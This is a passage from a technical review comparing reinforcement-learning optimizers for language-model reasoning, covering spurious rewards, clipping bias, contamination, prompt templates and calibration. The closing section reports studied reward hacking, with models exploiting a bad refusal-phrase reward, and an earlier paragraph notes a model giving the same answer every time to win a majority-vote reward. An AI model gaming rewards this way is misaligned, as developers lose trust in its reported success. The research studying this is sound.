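At 16 updates, LGPO leads by 0.10, but combining it with GRPO's clipped loss removes more than half of that lead. This fits the finding that clipping removes many unlikely tokens when rollouts are stale, and that wider clipping limits can speed up learning. A loss can therefore keep a run stable while slowing its progress. Confirming the size of the effect would take repeated runs, especially since DAPO's accuracy on the same puzzle rose slightly between two and 16 updates in the other study.

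Whether a run appears stable also depends on how long it lasts. With one update per batch, GRPO collapsed so late that Zhang and colleagues extended those runs from 300 steps to 800. A shorter comparison could have scored GRPO near its peak and missed the collapse.

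## Holding the optimizer fixed and changing the base model, prompt or reward

The studies discussed so far varied the optimizer and kept the model, prompt and reward fixed. Other studies used GRPO or a similar optimizer throughout and changed one of the other three. Their results help show whether a two- or three-point gap between optimizers is large.

### Different base models, same training

Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleRL-Zoo*, applied GRPO to ten base models from the Llama, Mistral, DeepSeek and Qwen families, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. Most became more accurate and wrote longer answers, but their behavior changed in different ways. Some, for example, wrote longer answers without checking earlier steps more often. The training recipe wasn't identical across models, because the team adjusted the difficulty of the problems to each one.

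Gandhi and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, trained two models of the same size, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, with identical reinforcement learning on the Countdown number puzzle. Qwen improved far more. Even before training, it often checked its results and backed out of failed attempts, while Llama rarely did. When the researchers fine-tuned Llama on examples of these habits and repeated the reinforcement learning, it matched or exceeded Qwen. Examples with wrong final answers worked about as well as correct ones, so the habits mattered more than correct answers.

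Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, controlled the starting point more tightly. They used arithmetic modulo 11 with arbitrary symbols in place of the numbers. In half of the problems, the model is given a starting value and a list of operations and has to find the result. In the other half, it is given the result instead and has to find the starting value. The model can work forward through the operations, which suits the first kind of problem, or undo them from the end, which suits the second.

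The researchers fine-tuned copies of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on forward solutions, backward solutions or an even mixture. All three versions solved about 80% of problems with two to five steps, though for different reasons. The forward-only version solved nearly all problems of the first kind and 60–65% of the second. The mixed version had learned both methods but applied one or the other at random.

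The three versions then diverged during GRPO training on problems with six to nine steps. Accuracy leveled off at about 60% for the forward-only version and 50% for the backward-only one, while the mixed version learned which method to use for each kind of problem and reached at least 95% with all three seeds. A different optimizer probably would not have closed the gap, because policy gradients only change the probabilities of responses that the policy already samples. The task is artificial, but the experiment isolates the effect of the starting model better than a comparison of Qwen with Llama, which differ in many ways.

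Pretraining can have a similar effect. In the Dr. GRPO paper, Liu and colleagues trained three versions of Llama-3.2-3B with the same optimizer and prompt template: the original model, one with extra pretraining on mathematical web text, and one with extra pretraining on that text plus questions joined directly to their answers. The table gives each version's average accuracy in percent over five mathematics benchmarks.

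| Starting model | Before training | After training | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 3.3 | 6.8 | 3.5 |
| With mathematical text | 6.0 | 14.8 | 8.8 |
| With mathematical text and question–answer pairs | 0.1 | 20.7 | 20.6 |

The version with the lowest score before training had the highest score afterward. Its starting score of 0.1% probably understates what it could do, because the template may have clashed with the plain question–answer text it had just been trained on. If so, part of the 20.6-point gain reflects ability the model already had. The final scores are a safer comparison, and they still differ by 13.9 points.

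Rahman and colleagues found a similar divide between model families when they trained with GRPO on only eight mathematics problems. They measured each model's gain on MATH-500 up to the point where its training reward stopped rising. Qwen2.5-1.5B gained 32.1 points over 170 steps, and Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B gained 29.7 points over 302 steps. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct learned to answer the training problems faster, leveling off after 55 steps, but gained only 10.8 points.

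Llama stopped improving even though its answers were more varied than Qwen's. In ratings by a language model, Llama's correct answers came with reasoning that did not support them more often than Qwen's did. Rahman and colleagues interpret this as memorization.

One experiment tested whether extra training before reinforcement learning would help the Llama-3.2-3B base model. It used two kinds of extra training: further pretraining on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text, and fine-tuning on 43,500 problems with either full reasoning or only the final solutions. The models were then trained with reinforcement learning under three difficult conditions: eight problems, mostly wrong labels, or rewards based on a majority vote. The model with both the further pretraining and the full reasoning examples did best under all three. The standard instruction-tuned Llama stayed flat or got worse.

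### Prompt templates and the apparent size of a gain

A base model's score before training also depends on how the question is presented. Liu and colleagues tested two Qwen2.5-Math base models with four kinds of prompt. The R1 template describes a conversation and includes an instruction to put the reasoning and answer inside separate tags. The Qwen-Math template uses the chat format of Qwen's own models, with an instruction to reason step by step and put the answer in a box. The third prompt was four worked examples followed by the question, and the fourth was the question alone. Scores are percentages averaged over five mathematics benchmarks.

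| Prompt | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|
| R1 template | 7.9 | 0.0 |
| Four worked examples | 19.7 | 23.8 |
| Qwen-Math template | 24.2 | 26.5 |
| Question alone | 33.1 | 38.2 |

The 7B Qwen model scores anywhere from 0% to 38% with the same weights, depending on the prompt template. Liu and colleagues suspect that Qwen's developers pretrained these models on questions followed directly by answers, so that anything added to the question makes it less familiar. Llama and DeepSeek base models, by contrast, tended to continue the text of a bare question, and the R1 template made them more likely to answer it. Any single template will therefore favor some model families over others in a comparison.

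The team then trained the 1.5B model with Dr. GRPO under both templates and with the question alone. Given a suitable set of training problems, all three versions reached about 40%. The apparent gain was about 32 points with the R1 template, 16 with the Qwen-Math template and 7 with the question alone. Most of the 32 points therefore came from recovering ability that the R1 template had suppressed.

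The same caution applies to the paper's best-known model, the 7B model that averaged 51.4%. It was trained with the Qwen-Math template. The base model scored 26.5% with that template, so the gain was 24.9 points. Measured against the base model's score with its best prompt, the gain was 13.2 points. A paper introducing a new optimizer could report either number, and the larger one would make the optimizer look almost twice as effective.

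The choice of training problems mattered more under some templates than others. With the R1 template, performance plateaued lower when the problem set was small and narrow. With the Qwen-Math template, the best result came from training on GSM8K, whose problems are much easier than the test problems. Liu and colleagues argue that when the template suits the model, the model needs little new knowledge from training, so easy problems are enough to reinforce correct reasoning.

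Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven popular reinforcement-learning papers and found that most reported much lower scores for their starting models than Qwen's own releases or standardized evaluations did. In several cases, the trained model scored below a properly evaluated version of the model it started from. Some of the reference scores used worked examples in the prompt while the papers did not, so those comparisons are inexact. But adding worked examples takes little effort, and a model with improved reasoning should at least outscore its starting model prompted that way.

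### Random and wrong rewards on Qwen

One of those seven papers reported the most surprising result in this literature. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on the same collection of problems under five different rewards:

- The correct-answer reward is 1 if the final answer is right.
- The majority-vote reward is 1 if the answer matches the one that the untrained model gave most often in 64 attempts.
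- The wrong-answer reward uses only problems where that most frequent answer was wrong, and is 1 if the model repeats it.
- The random reward is 1 half of the time, regardless of the answer.
- The format reward is 1 if the response contains an answer in a box.

The untrained model scored 49.4% on MATH-500 with Qwen's default prompt. The table's middle column gives the gain over that score. The last column compares the trained model with the 69.0% that Liu and colleagues measured for the same base model when given only the question.

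| Reward | Accuracy after training (%) | Gain over default prompt | Difference from question alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 78.5 | +29.1 | +9.5 |
| Majority vote | 76.5 | +27.1 | +7.5 |
| Wrong answer | 73.5 | +24.1 | +4.5 |
| Random | 70.8 | +21.4 | +1.8 |
| Format | 63.2 | +13.8 | −5.8 |

Random rewards produced 74% as much gain as correct rewards, although they contain no information about the answers. But the random-reward model scores only 1.8 points higher than the base model with the better prompt, which is within sampling error for 500 problems. The last column is approximate because the two studies used different evaluation settings, though their scores for the base model with Qwen's own template are close (49.4% and 50.6%).

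The same team found that an irrelevant prompt could do almost as much as training. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a post by the researchers, reports that placeholder text raised the untrained model's MATH-500 score by 19.4 points over the default prompt, to about 69%. That is close to the score with the question alone. The default prompt was evidently a poor one for this model, and training with random rewards may have done little more than make up for it. Shao and colleagues report that their training results hold up under other prompts, even though the starting scores differ widely.

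Spurious rewards mostly failed outside the Qwen family. OLMo2-7B, which started at 9.0%, improved substantially only when rewarded for correct answers. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which started at 36.8%, improved with informative rewards, but spurious ones left it about the same or made it worse. Within the Qwen family, random rewards worked more slowly on the 1.5B mathematics model.

### Reasoning in code

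Shao and colleagues traced part of the gain to the Python code that Qwen2.5-Math-7B already wrote as part of its reasoning before RL training. Code appeared in 65% of its answers to MATH-500, although the model could not run it and had to predict the output. Its answers were correct 60.9% of the time with code and 28.0% without. Training with random rewards increased the share of answers with code to as much as 95.6%.

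A rough calculation shows how much this switch could contribute. If the accuracy of each kind of answer stayed the same, a model that used code 95.6% of the time would score

$$0.956\times 60.9+0.044\times 28.0\approx 59.5\%.$$

That would be a gain of about 10 points, or half of the 21.4 that random rewards produced. In the team's own breakdown, a similar share of the gain (58%, averaged over the rewards) came from problems where the model had switched from ordinary language to code.

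Experiments that forced models to start with code give evidence that using code affects their scores. Forcing the untrained model to begin with a sentence about solving the problem in Python raised its score by 15.0 points. The same sentence lowered the score by 19.4 points for Qwen2.5-7B, a general-purpose model, and by 28.6 points for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Qwen2.5-7B used code in 92% of its answers but was much more accurate without it, and training with the rewards that improved its score reduced its use of code.

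Code explains only part of the gains. When the team changed the format reward so that answers with code earned nothing, that reward stopped improving Qwen2.5-Math-7B. With the same change, the wrong-answer reward still improved the model on MATH-500, though its gains on harder tests were smaller. Many of the wrong labels are close to the true answer, so this reward may still favor mostly sound reasoning. It also requires a readable final answer, which makes it partly a format reward.

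### How clipping could turn random rewards into a signal

A random reward shouldn't change a model in any consistent direction. GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward, so the advantages average zero however many rollouts are rewarded. They are also unrelated to what the rollouts contain. The expected advantage is therefore zero for correct and incorrect answers alike, and so is the expected gradient.

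Clipping breaks this balance, because it blocks only positive updates above the upper limit and only negative ones below the lower limit. Averaged over random advantages, the gradient for a token with importance ratio $\rho$ is $g(\rho)\nabla\rho$, with

$$g(\rho)=\begin{cases}+\mu & \text{if } \rho<1-\varepsilon,\\ 0 & \text{if } 1-\varepsilon\le\rho\le 1+\varepsilon,\\ -\mu & \text{if } \rho>1+\varepsilon,\end{cases}$$

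where $\mu$ is half the average size of the advantages. Tokens inside the limits have no average drift, and tokens outside them move back toward their old probability. This assumes that a token's ratio is unrelated to its own advantage, which is reasonable if the trainer uses each rollout for only one update.

The drift favors tokens that already have a high probability. As the DAPO team had noted, these tokens can never reach the upper limit. They can still fall below the lower limit, where the average update pushes them back up, so they are corrected upward but never downward. A token with a probability of 0.5 can cross either limit and so be corrected in either direction. Over many updates, this asymmetry could strengthen whatever the model already tends to do, including writing code.

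On this account, the gain from random rewards is partly an effect of the optimizer. Shao and colleagues tested this by removing clipping in three ways. They disabled it in the code, or changed either of two batch sizes so that the trainer made only one update per round of sampling and every ratio stayed at 1. None of these runs reproduced the gain within 650 steps. But with other random seeds, runs without clipping sometimes improved and sometimes got worse, so a single failed run would be weak evidence. Runs with clipping were more consistent, gaining 15 to 20 points with reward probabilities of 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.001.

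The first version of the paper by Shao and colleagues left open exactly how random rewards improve Qwen2.5-Math models, while the February 2026 revision attributes the gains to clipping. In comparisons of clipping rules on these models, a new rule could therefore score higher because it strengthens existing behaviors more, even if the model learns no better from correct answers. Also running each rule with random rewards would help to distinguish these two effects.

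### Had Qwen already seen the test?

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, proposed that random rewards help Qwen retrieve answers it had memorized. They gave each model the first 60% of each test question and checked whether it could complete the rest word for word. The table shows the percentage of questions each model completed exactly.

| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
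|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6 | 21.2 | 3.8 |
| AMC | 42.2 | 33.7 | 0.0 |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0 | 13.3 | 0.0 |
| AIME 2025 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

These numbers are hard to explain unless Qwen's training data included the older tests. Qwen2.5-Math-7B also answered 53.6% of MATH-500 questions correctly when given only 60% of each question and no template. That is higher than the 49.4% it scored in the study by Shao and colleagues with the complete questions and the default prompt.

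*Spurious Rewards* shows the same divide. On AIME 2024, rewarding random or wrong answers raised the score by 10.2 points in each case, and rewarding correct answers raised it by 15.3. On AIME 2025, whose questions postdate the models' training data, rewarding correct answers had a clear advantage, and the other rewards changed the score by −0.4 to +4.5 points. Each test has only 30 problems, so the contrast is imprecise, but it is what we would expect from contamination.

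For a clean test, Wu and colleagues generated random arithmetic expressions with up to 20 steps. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 problems with five steps, and in a separate run on 700 with ten. Their reward for an answer $a$ when the true value is $b$ gives partial credit for being close:

$$r=1-\tfrac12\min(|a-b|,1)-\tfrac12\min\!\left(\frac{|a-b|}{|b|+\epsilon},1\right),$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The true values had many decimal places, so an all-or-nothing reward would almost never have been positive. With correct rewards, the model improved steadily and passed the best score that the untrained model achieved in 16 attempts. Random rewards made training unstable and brought at most small gains. When the team reversed the reward, performance collapsed.

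Wu and colleagues conclude that contamination, not mathematical strength, explains the earlier gains. Their audit is convincing, but the arithmetic test doesn't settle what caused the gains. Long decimal arithmetic differs from MATH-500 in more than its novelty, and the model may have had no suitable behavior for random rewards to strengthen. Shao and colleagues also found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B stayed accurate when they changed the numbers in familiar problems, which pure recall can't easily explain, although the model stopped using code when they retold the problems as different stories.

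The two accounts are partly compatible. Wu and colleagues accept that clipping favors likely tokens, and use this to explain how the model retrieves memorized answers. In their view, the tokens of a memorized solution already have high probabilities, so training with random rewards strengthens them. In the ten-step arithmetic problems, typical tokens had probabilities near 0.5, where the bias has little effect. The accounts differ mainly on whether clipping strengthens a general habit or specific memories. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) supports the memorization account, proposing that spurious rewards switch Qwen2.5 from general reasoning to retrieving stored answers.

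*The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination* ran a controlled comparison between models that had seen test problems during pretraining and models that had not. Later reinforcement learning on clean data made the leaked information resurface. But it also improved scores on related tests that had not leaked, while supervised fine-tuning inflated scores only on the leaked ones. A gain on a contaminated test can therefore reflect both recall and real improvement.

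### Gains that neither account predicts

Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, suggest that clipping and contamination do not fully explain the gains from random rewards. They found that clipping under random rewards lowers a model's entropy, but that lower entropy by itself doesn't improve accuracy. For gains outside contaminated settings, they propose an explanation based on how often random rewards happen to favor wrong answers over right ones. They also argue that their training problems do not overlap with Qwen2.5-Math's data.

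*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on imperfect rewards, describes a related argument that the clipping bias is too small to carry a useful signal and that the strength of the starting model matters more. The concern about size is reasonable, because only tokens outside the clipping limits contribute to the bias, and in the experiments behind Lite PPO, clipping affected only about 0.3% of tokens in base models. But a small bias in a constant direction can add up over hundreds of steps, while random noise partly cancels out.

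*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained a partly pretrained OLMo-2 model with random rewards on questions made of random tokens. When the prompt included an instruction to solve a math problem and put the answer on a final line, held-out accuracy rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5% in 500 steps, but the outcome was very different without the instruction. The same pattern appeared in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, so the effect isn't limited to Qwen. The random tokens contained no test questions to memorize. Some of the increase may come from learning the requested answer format, since a correct answer in the wrong format would score zero.

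*Checking the Checkers* describes the cause as unresolved because the studies differ in their prompts, clipping and models. To separate the explanations, an experiment could train one model with and without clipping, under a good and a bad prompt, and test it on leaked and new problems. It would need several seeds, since unclipped runs with random rewards can improve or worsen the model's performance.

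### Partly wrong rewards

Most developers face a less extreme problem because their checker is usually right. Rahman and colleagues replaced a share of the correct labels with the model's own most frequent wrong answer. With up to 30% wrong labels, most models did about as well as with clean labels. Qwen models kept their gains in mathematics and science with up to 70% wrong labels, while Llama got worse at 50%. On graph puzzles, which are rare in pretraining data, Qwen also got worse at 50%. Tolerance for wrong labels therefore depended on how well pretraining had prepared the model for the subject.

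They also tested rewards that need no labels. Rewarding a model for its own confidence eventually led to collapse in every setting. Rewarding agreement with the majority vote among the model's own answers helped only the mathematics-specialized Qwen models. On science problems, Qwen2.5-3B improved at first but collapsed after 500 steps, when it learned to make its votes agree by giving the same answer every time. In the shorter runs by Shao and colleagues, majority voting had worked nearly as well as rewarding correct answers, so whether a reward appears to work can depend on both the model and the length of training.

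### Comparing the sizes of the effects

The table shows these results alongside Yue and colleagues' comparison of six optimizers. Each range runs from the worst option to the best, in percent or percentage points.

| What changed | Model and test | Options | Before training | After training | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimizer | Qwen2.5-7B, MATH500 | 6 | 34.5 | 73.5–75.6 | 39.0–41.1 |
| Optimizer | Qwen2.5-7B, held-out Omni-MATH | 6 | 10.2 | 23.8–28.1 | 13.6–17.9 |
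| Earlier pretraining | Llama-3.2-3B, five benchmarks | 3 | 0.1–6.0 | 6.8–20.7 | 3.5–20.6 |
| Prompt template | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, five benchmarks | 3 | 7.9–33.1 | about 40 | about 7–32 |
| Reward | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH-500 | 5 | 49.4 | 63.2–78.5 | 13.8–29.1 |

Final scores differ by 13.9 points across base model versions and by 15.3 across rewards, compared with 2.1 and 4.3 across optimizers. Model size also had a larger effect than the loss function in ScaleRL's final recipe, where a larger model raised the asymptote by 10 points. Changing the template produces the widest range of gains but barely affects the final score, provided the training problems are suitable. Comparing optimizers by the gains reported in different papers can therefore be badly misleading if the papers used different templates.

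These ranges depend heavily on which options the researchers tried. A random reward removes all information about correctness, which is a more drastic change than a new clipping limit. Replacing correct answers with majority votes, a milder change, lowered the score by only 2.0 points, about the same as the gap between the best and worst optimizers on MATH500. Extra pretraining on billions of tokens is also a much bigger change than editing a few lines of a loss function.

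The range of scores across optimizers would also widen if it included bad choices. All six optimizers in the table worked, but the two PPO runs on Qwen2.5-32B that differed mainly in $\lambda$ scored 5% and 48% on AIME 2024, a larger gap than any range of final scores in the table.

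## Behavior beyond accuracy: diversity, style and what training changes

Two optimizers can produce models that are equally accurate on single attempts but behave differently. One model may solve more problems when it gets many attempts, write in another style, or express too much confidence in its answers.

### Solving problems in 256 attempts

Yue and colleagues also measured pass@256 for the six optimizers they compared on Qwen2.5-7B. The table gives the percentage of problems each model solved at least once in 256 attempts.

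| Optimizer | Training problems | Held-out Omni-MATH | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 67.2 | 69.1 | 96.2 |
| REINFORCE++ | 67.7 | 69.7 | 96.8 |
| RLOO | 66.4 | 69.2 | 97.4 |
| PPO | 65.8 | 69.2 | 97.2 |
| GRPO | 66.3 | 68.3 | 97.2 |
| ReMax | 65.5 | 67.5 | 96.6 |
| DAPO | 66.1 | 67.0 | 96.4 |
| GRPO, 300 steps | 65.3 | 66.6 | 96.0 |
| GRPO, 450 steps | 64.3 | 63.9 | 95.4 |

On the 821 held-out problems, the six optimizers range from 67.0% for DAPO to 69.7% for REINFORCE++, a gap of about 22 problems. After about 150 steps, three of the six match or slightly exceed the base model on these problems, and all six exceed it on MATH500. These results contrast with Yue and colleagues' argument that reinforcement learning narrows the range of problems a model can solve.

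Small differences in this table are unreliable, because one lucky answer is enough for a problem to count as solved. If 80 of the held-out problems had an even chance of being solved in 256 attempts, luck alone would give each score a standard error of about half a point.

DAPO's low score probably reflects how far its training had progressed. GRPO's held-out pass@256 fell from 68.3% to 63.9% between steps 150 and 450, which is more than the gap between the best and worst optimizers. DAPO's accuracy on the training problems matched GRPO's after roughly 256 steps. At that point, GRPO's interpolated pass@256 is 67.1% on the held-out problems and 96.4% on MATH500, almost exactly the same as DAPO's scores.

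RLOO and REINFORCE++ did better than GRPO on the held-out problems at both pass@1 and pass@256, so higher accuracy doesn't always come with lower coverage. The gaps at pass@256 are only 0.9 and 1.4 points, though.

### Which style wins

A model can solve the same share of problems while writing its answers very differently. To find out where a trained model's style comes from, Zhao, Meterez and colleagues (2025), in *Echo Chamber*, pretrained small models from scratch on known mixtures of data. The models had 150 million or 1 billion parameters. Besides general mathematical text, the mixtures contained up to three sets of solved problems, each with a recognizable format:

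- TinyGSM has solutions written as Python functions.
- OpenMathInstruct1 also has solutions in code, but between special tags.
- OpenMathInstruct2 has solutions in ordinary language.

The researchers then trained the models on GSM8K word problems with PPO, GRPO or expert iteration, a form of rejection sampling. Under PPO, a 150M model that had seen all three formats switched almost entirely to the TinyGSM format within one pass through the problems. Most of its gain in accuracy came during the switch. Its pass@64 had declined slightly by the end of training.

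PPO training did not always settle on the format that was most common or most accurate at the start. One 150M model initially wrote 62% of its answers in the OpenMathInstruct1 format and 28% in the TinyGSM format, but settled on TinyGSM. A model pretrained on twice as much OpenMathInstruct1 started with a similar mix but settled on OpenMathInstruct1, even though its TinyGSM answers had been more accurate, and its final accuracy was lower as a result.

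GRPO led to the same format as PPO in both cases. GRPO training was less stable than PPO, and accuracy often collapsed briefly before recovering. In one run, the model seemed about to settle on ordinary language but then switched to TinyGSM, so a shorter run would have suggested a different preferred format. Model size had a clearer effect on the format than the choice between PPO and GRPO. When pretraining included all three formats, PPO led the 150M model to write TinyGSM code and the 1B model to write ordinary language.

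Unlike the other algorithms, expert iteration shifted the mix of formats only mildly. It was also less accurate than PPO. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to their procedure, which restarted from the original base model in every round. The small shift may therefore result more from restarting than from learning only from correct answers.

PPO and GRPO did differ in how completely they removed the losing formats. With a stronger penalty for moving away from the reference model, PPO kept some answers in ordinary language and its pass@64 stayed stable, whereas GRPO still converged on the TinyGSM format. Zhao and colleagues point out that their PPO code put the penalty in the reward and their GRPO code put it in the loss. The penalty doesn't reliably preserve coverage. When Yue and colleagues added a weak one to GRPO, pass@1 stayed about the same but pass@128 was much lower.

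The optimizer may also affect how an agent behaves. *Rethinking the Design of Reinforcement Learning-Based Deep Research Agents* (2025) replaced GRPO with RLOO in an agent that researches questions on the web, and kept all other settings unchanged. The agent trained with RLOO earned higher rewards, wrote more and opened more web pages as training progressed. The extra reading may have caused the higher reward, or both may have occurred because RLOO changed the starting model more in the same number of updates.

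### Which weights change

If optimizers change a model in similar ways, their updates might affect the same weights. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared published models before and after reinforcement learning and found that 68.5% to 96% of the stored weights had not changed. It then tested whether different runs from the same starting model changed the same weights. For each pair, the table takes the run that changed fewer weights and gives the share of those weights that the other run also changed.

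| What differed between the runs | Overlap (%) | Expected by chance (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Random seed | 60.5 | 36.7 |
| Training data | 67.1 | 36.7 |
| Seed, data and algorithm | 59.1 | 23.0 |

The three pairs of runs were 38%, 48% and 47% of the way from chance to complete overlap, so changing the algorithm didn't visibly reduce the similarity. However, the last pair used a different starting model from the others, and its algorithms were DPO and PRIME rather than PPO and GRPO. DPO learns from fixed pairs of better and worse answers, while PRIME samples new answers and also rewards intermediate steps.

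In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared five models trained from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B on different data, four with GRPO and one with REINFORCE++. They measured the overlap between each pair of models in one layer, dividing the number of weights that both runs had changed by the number that at least one had changed. The overlap averaged 0.55 to 0.60 across all pairs, depending on the weight matrix, compared with 0.37 to 0.47 expected by chance. Only four of the ten pairs compare GRPO with REINFORCE++, and the average doesn't show whether those four overlap less than the other six.

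Rounding can produce some of this overlap. In the BF16 number format, weights between 1 and 2 can change only in steps of about 0.008, while weights near 0.01 can change in steps of about 0.00006. An update that is too small to change a large weight can therefore still change a small one. Runs from the same base model start with the same small weights, so the sets of weights they change should overlap more than chance even if their updates have little in common.

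Zhu and colleagues confirmed that rounding hides many changes. When they raised the learning rate, most of the apparently unchanged weights changed too. They argue that the structure of the pretrained model also steers updates toward certain regions. As evidence, they report that the overlap disappeared when they rotated the model's weight matrices without altering its outputs. But rotation also changes which weights are small, so rounding could also explain this result.

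The optimizers also change a model's weights in a similar way. Cai, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, reduced the change in each weight matrix to its strongest component, the product of one column of numbers and one row. After rescaling, these components alone recovered nearly all of the improvement in reasoning for models trained with PPO, RLOO, GRPO, Dr. GRPO and DAPO. The reduction worked poorly for models trained by imitating written solutions.

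Neither kind of similarity means that the models learned the same thing under different optimizers. A weight counts as shared even if one run raised it and the other lowered it, and two simple updates can point in unrelated directions. A more direct test would be to train one base model with several optimizers and compare the directions of the updates, using repeated runs of each optimizer as a baseline.

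### Which tokens change

Akgül, Kannan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning*, had base models answer MATH-500 questions and checked at every position whether the trained version would have chosen a different token. The two differed at only 1% to 4% of positions, mostly where the base model was uncertain. At those positions, the trained model's choice was nearly always among the base model's five most likely tokens.

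The pattern was similar under GRPO and PPO but differed in degree. At 1.03% of positions, the GRPO model trained from Qwen2.5-7B preferred a token that the base model ranked second to fifth. For the PPO model trained from the same base, the figure was 3.96%. The optimizer may not explain this fourfold difference, because the models came from two projects, SimpleRL-Zoo and Open-Reasoner-Zero, which also used different training problems and settings.

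Akgül and colleagues report that replacing the base model's token with the trained model's wherever the two disagreed reproduced the trained model's accuracy exactly. The design guarantees this match. Both models always chose their most likely token, so the replacements produce the trained model's answer. The experiment confirms that the disagreements are rare, but the exact match adds no further evidence.

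Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, ran a more informative version with random sampling. They tested Qwen3-4B-Base and a copy trained with GRPO on 120 AIME problems. At the positions where the two models' most likely tokens differed, about 4% of the total, they used the trained model's token. Everywhere else, they sampled from the base model as usual. The table shows how often a single attempt succeeded.

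| Method | Pass@1 (%) | Share of the gain recovered (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.0 | 0 |
| Base model, forced to begin with "Alright" | 13.2 | 35 |
| Trained model's token at disagreements | 18.4 | 90.5 |
| Trained model | 19.3 | 100 |

The trained model usually began its responses with "Alright". Forcing the base model to do the same recovered about a third of the accuracy gain from training, so an apparently stylistic habit can affect accuracy. Most of the improvement came from word choices later in the response, and inserting words such as "Wait" by fixed rules didn't reproduce that improvement.

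The combined method also kept more of the base model's variety. It solved 67.5% of the problems within 256 attempts, compared with 61.4% for the trained model. A model can therefore gain most of the accuracy while losing less coverage than it did with GRPO training here, although the combined method has to run both models at every step.

This study used only GRPO, so it doesn't compare optimizers. Researchers could use its method to compare PPO, GRPO and RLOO models trained from the same base model on the same problems. If the three models disagreed with the base model in similar ways, that would suggest that training had led to similar decisions under each optimizer.

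### Equal accuracy, different confidence

The clearest evidence that an optimizer can change behavior without changing accuracy concerns model confidence. In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) trained models to predict the probability of uncertain events. One task was a simulation with known probabilities. In the other, Qwen3-4B predicted whether disabling a gene would strongly affect a cell, and its predictions were checked against laboratory results. The reward was the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual outcome.

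The table gives the calibration error, which is the average gap between the predicted probabilities and how often the events occurred. For accuracy, a prediction counts as correct if it was on the right side of 50%.

| Optimizer | Calibration error, simulation | Calibration error, genes | Accuracy, genes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.292 | 0.67 |
| GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation | 0.002 | 0.036 | 0.68 |
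| RLOO | 0.002 | 0.040 | 0.68 |
| PPO | 0.005 | 0.038 | 0.67 |

All four methods were about equally accurate, but standard GRPO made the model badly overconfident. In the simulation, it drove predictions to the lowest or highest probability allowed. Removing the division by the standard deviation fixed the problem.

A small example shows why the division has this effect. Suppose an event has a true probability of 70%, and half of a group's rollouts predict 60% while the other half predict 80%. If the event happens, the reward is −0.51 for predicting 60% and −0.22 for predicting 80%. If it doesn't, the rewards are −0.92 and −1.61. After subtracting the group mean, a prediction of 80% has an advantage of +0.14 when the event happens and −0.35 when it doesn't. Its average advantage is

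$$0.7\times 0.144-0.3\times 0.347\approx -0.003,$$

so the update barely favors either prediction. GRPO also divides by the group's standard deviation, which turns the two advantages into +1 and −1. The average becomes

$$0.7\times 1-0.3\times 1=+0.4,$$

and training pushes the model toward 80%. The division removes the information that being confidently wrong costs more than being confidently right gains. The same push would then favor 90% over 80%, and so on up to the limit.

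The division can cause distortions other than overconfidence. *AlphaBet* (2026), which trains agents to forecast events, derives that it can also flatten the predicted probabilities or shift them between outcomes. The paper's training recipe leaves the division out.

*When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) found a related effect with a reward for diversity. In a case where two answers should survive training, theory predicted that with groups of four, the more common answer would have a share of 0.875 without the division and 0.686 with it. A 9B model trained with the division reached 0.695. But the division made little difference on a set of opinion questions.

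GRPO risks making models overconfident when the outcome is uncertain and the size of the reward carries information, as in forecasting. These results don't show the same effect in mathematics. If every problem has a fixed answer and the reward is 0 or 1, dividing by the standard deviation only rescales the update for each prompt. Dr. GRPO should avoid the problem, and normalizing over a large batch should avoid most of it, though Bereket and Leskovec didn't test batch normalization.

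### Reward hacking

*Reward hacking* means earning a high reward without doing what the developers intended. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares how often it occurred under GRPO, RLOO and DAPO. The researchers trained Qwen3-VL models, which accept images and text, to answer harmless questions and refuse risky ones. For this comparison, they used a deliberately bad reward of +5 for one exact refusal phrase and −1 for anything else. The table shows the percentage of responses judged to be reward hacking.

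| Optimizer | 2B model | 8B model |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 48–53 | 48–53 |
| RLOO | 67–68 | 67–68 |
| DAPO | 67.2 | 45.5 |

The ranges for GRPO and RLOO cover all the model sizes tested. At 2B, GRPO led to much less reward hacking than the other two, but at 8B it was close to DAPO. Yao and colleagues recommend GRPO when developers don't trust the reward. They suggest that its normalization weakens the extreme reward, while RLOO passes it on in full.

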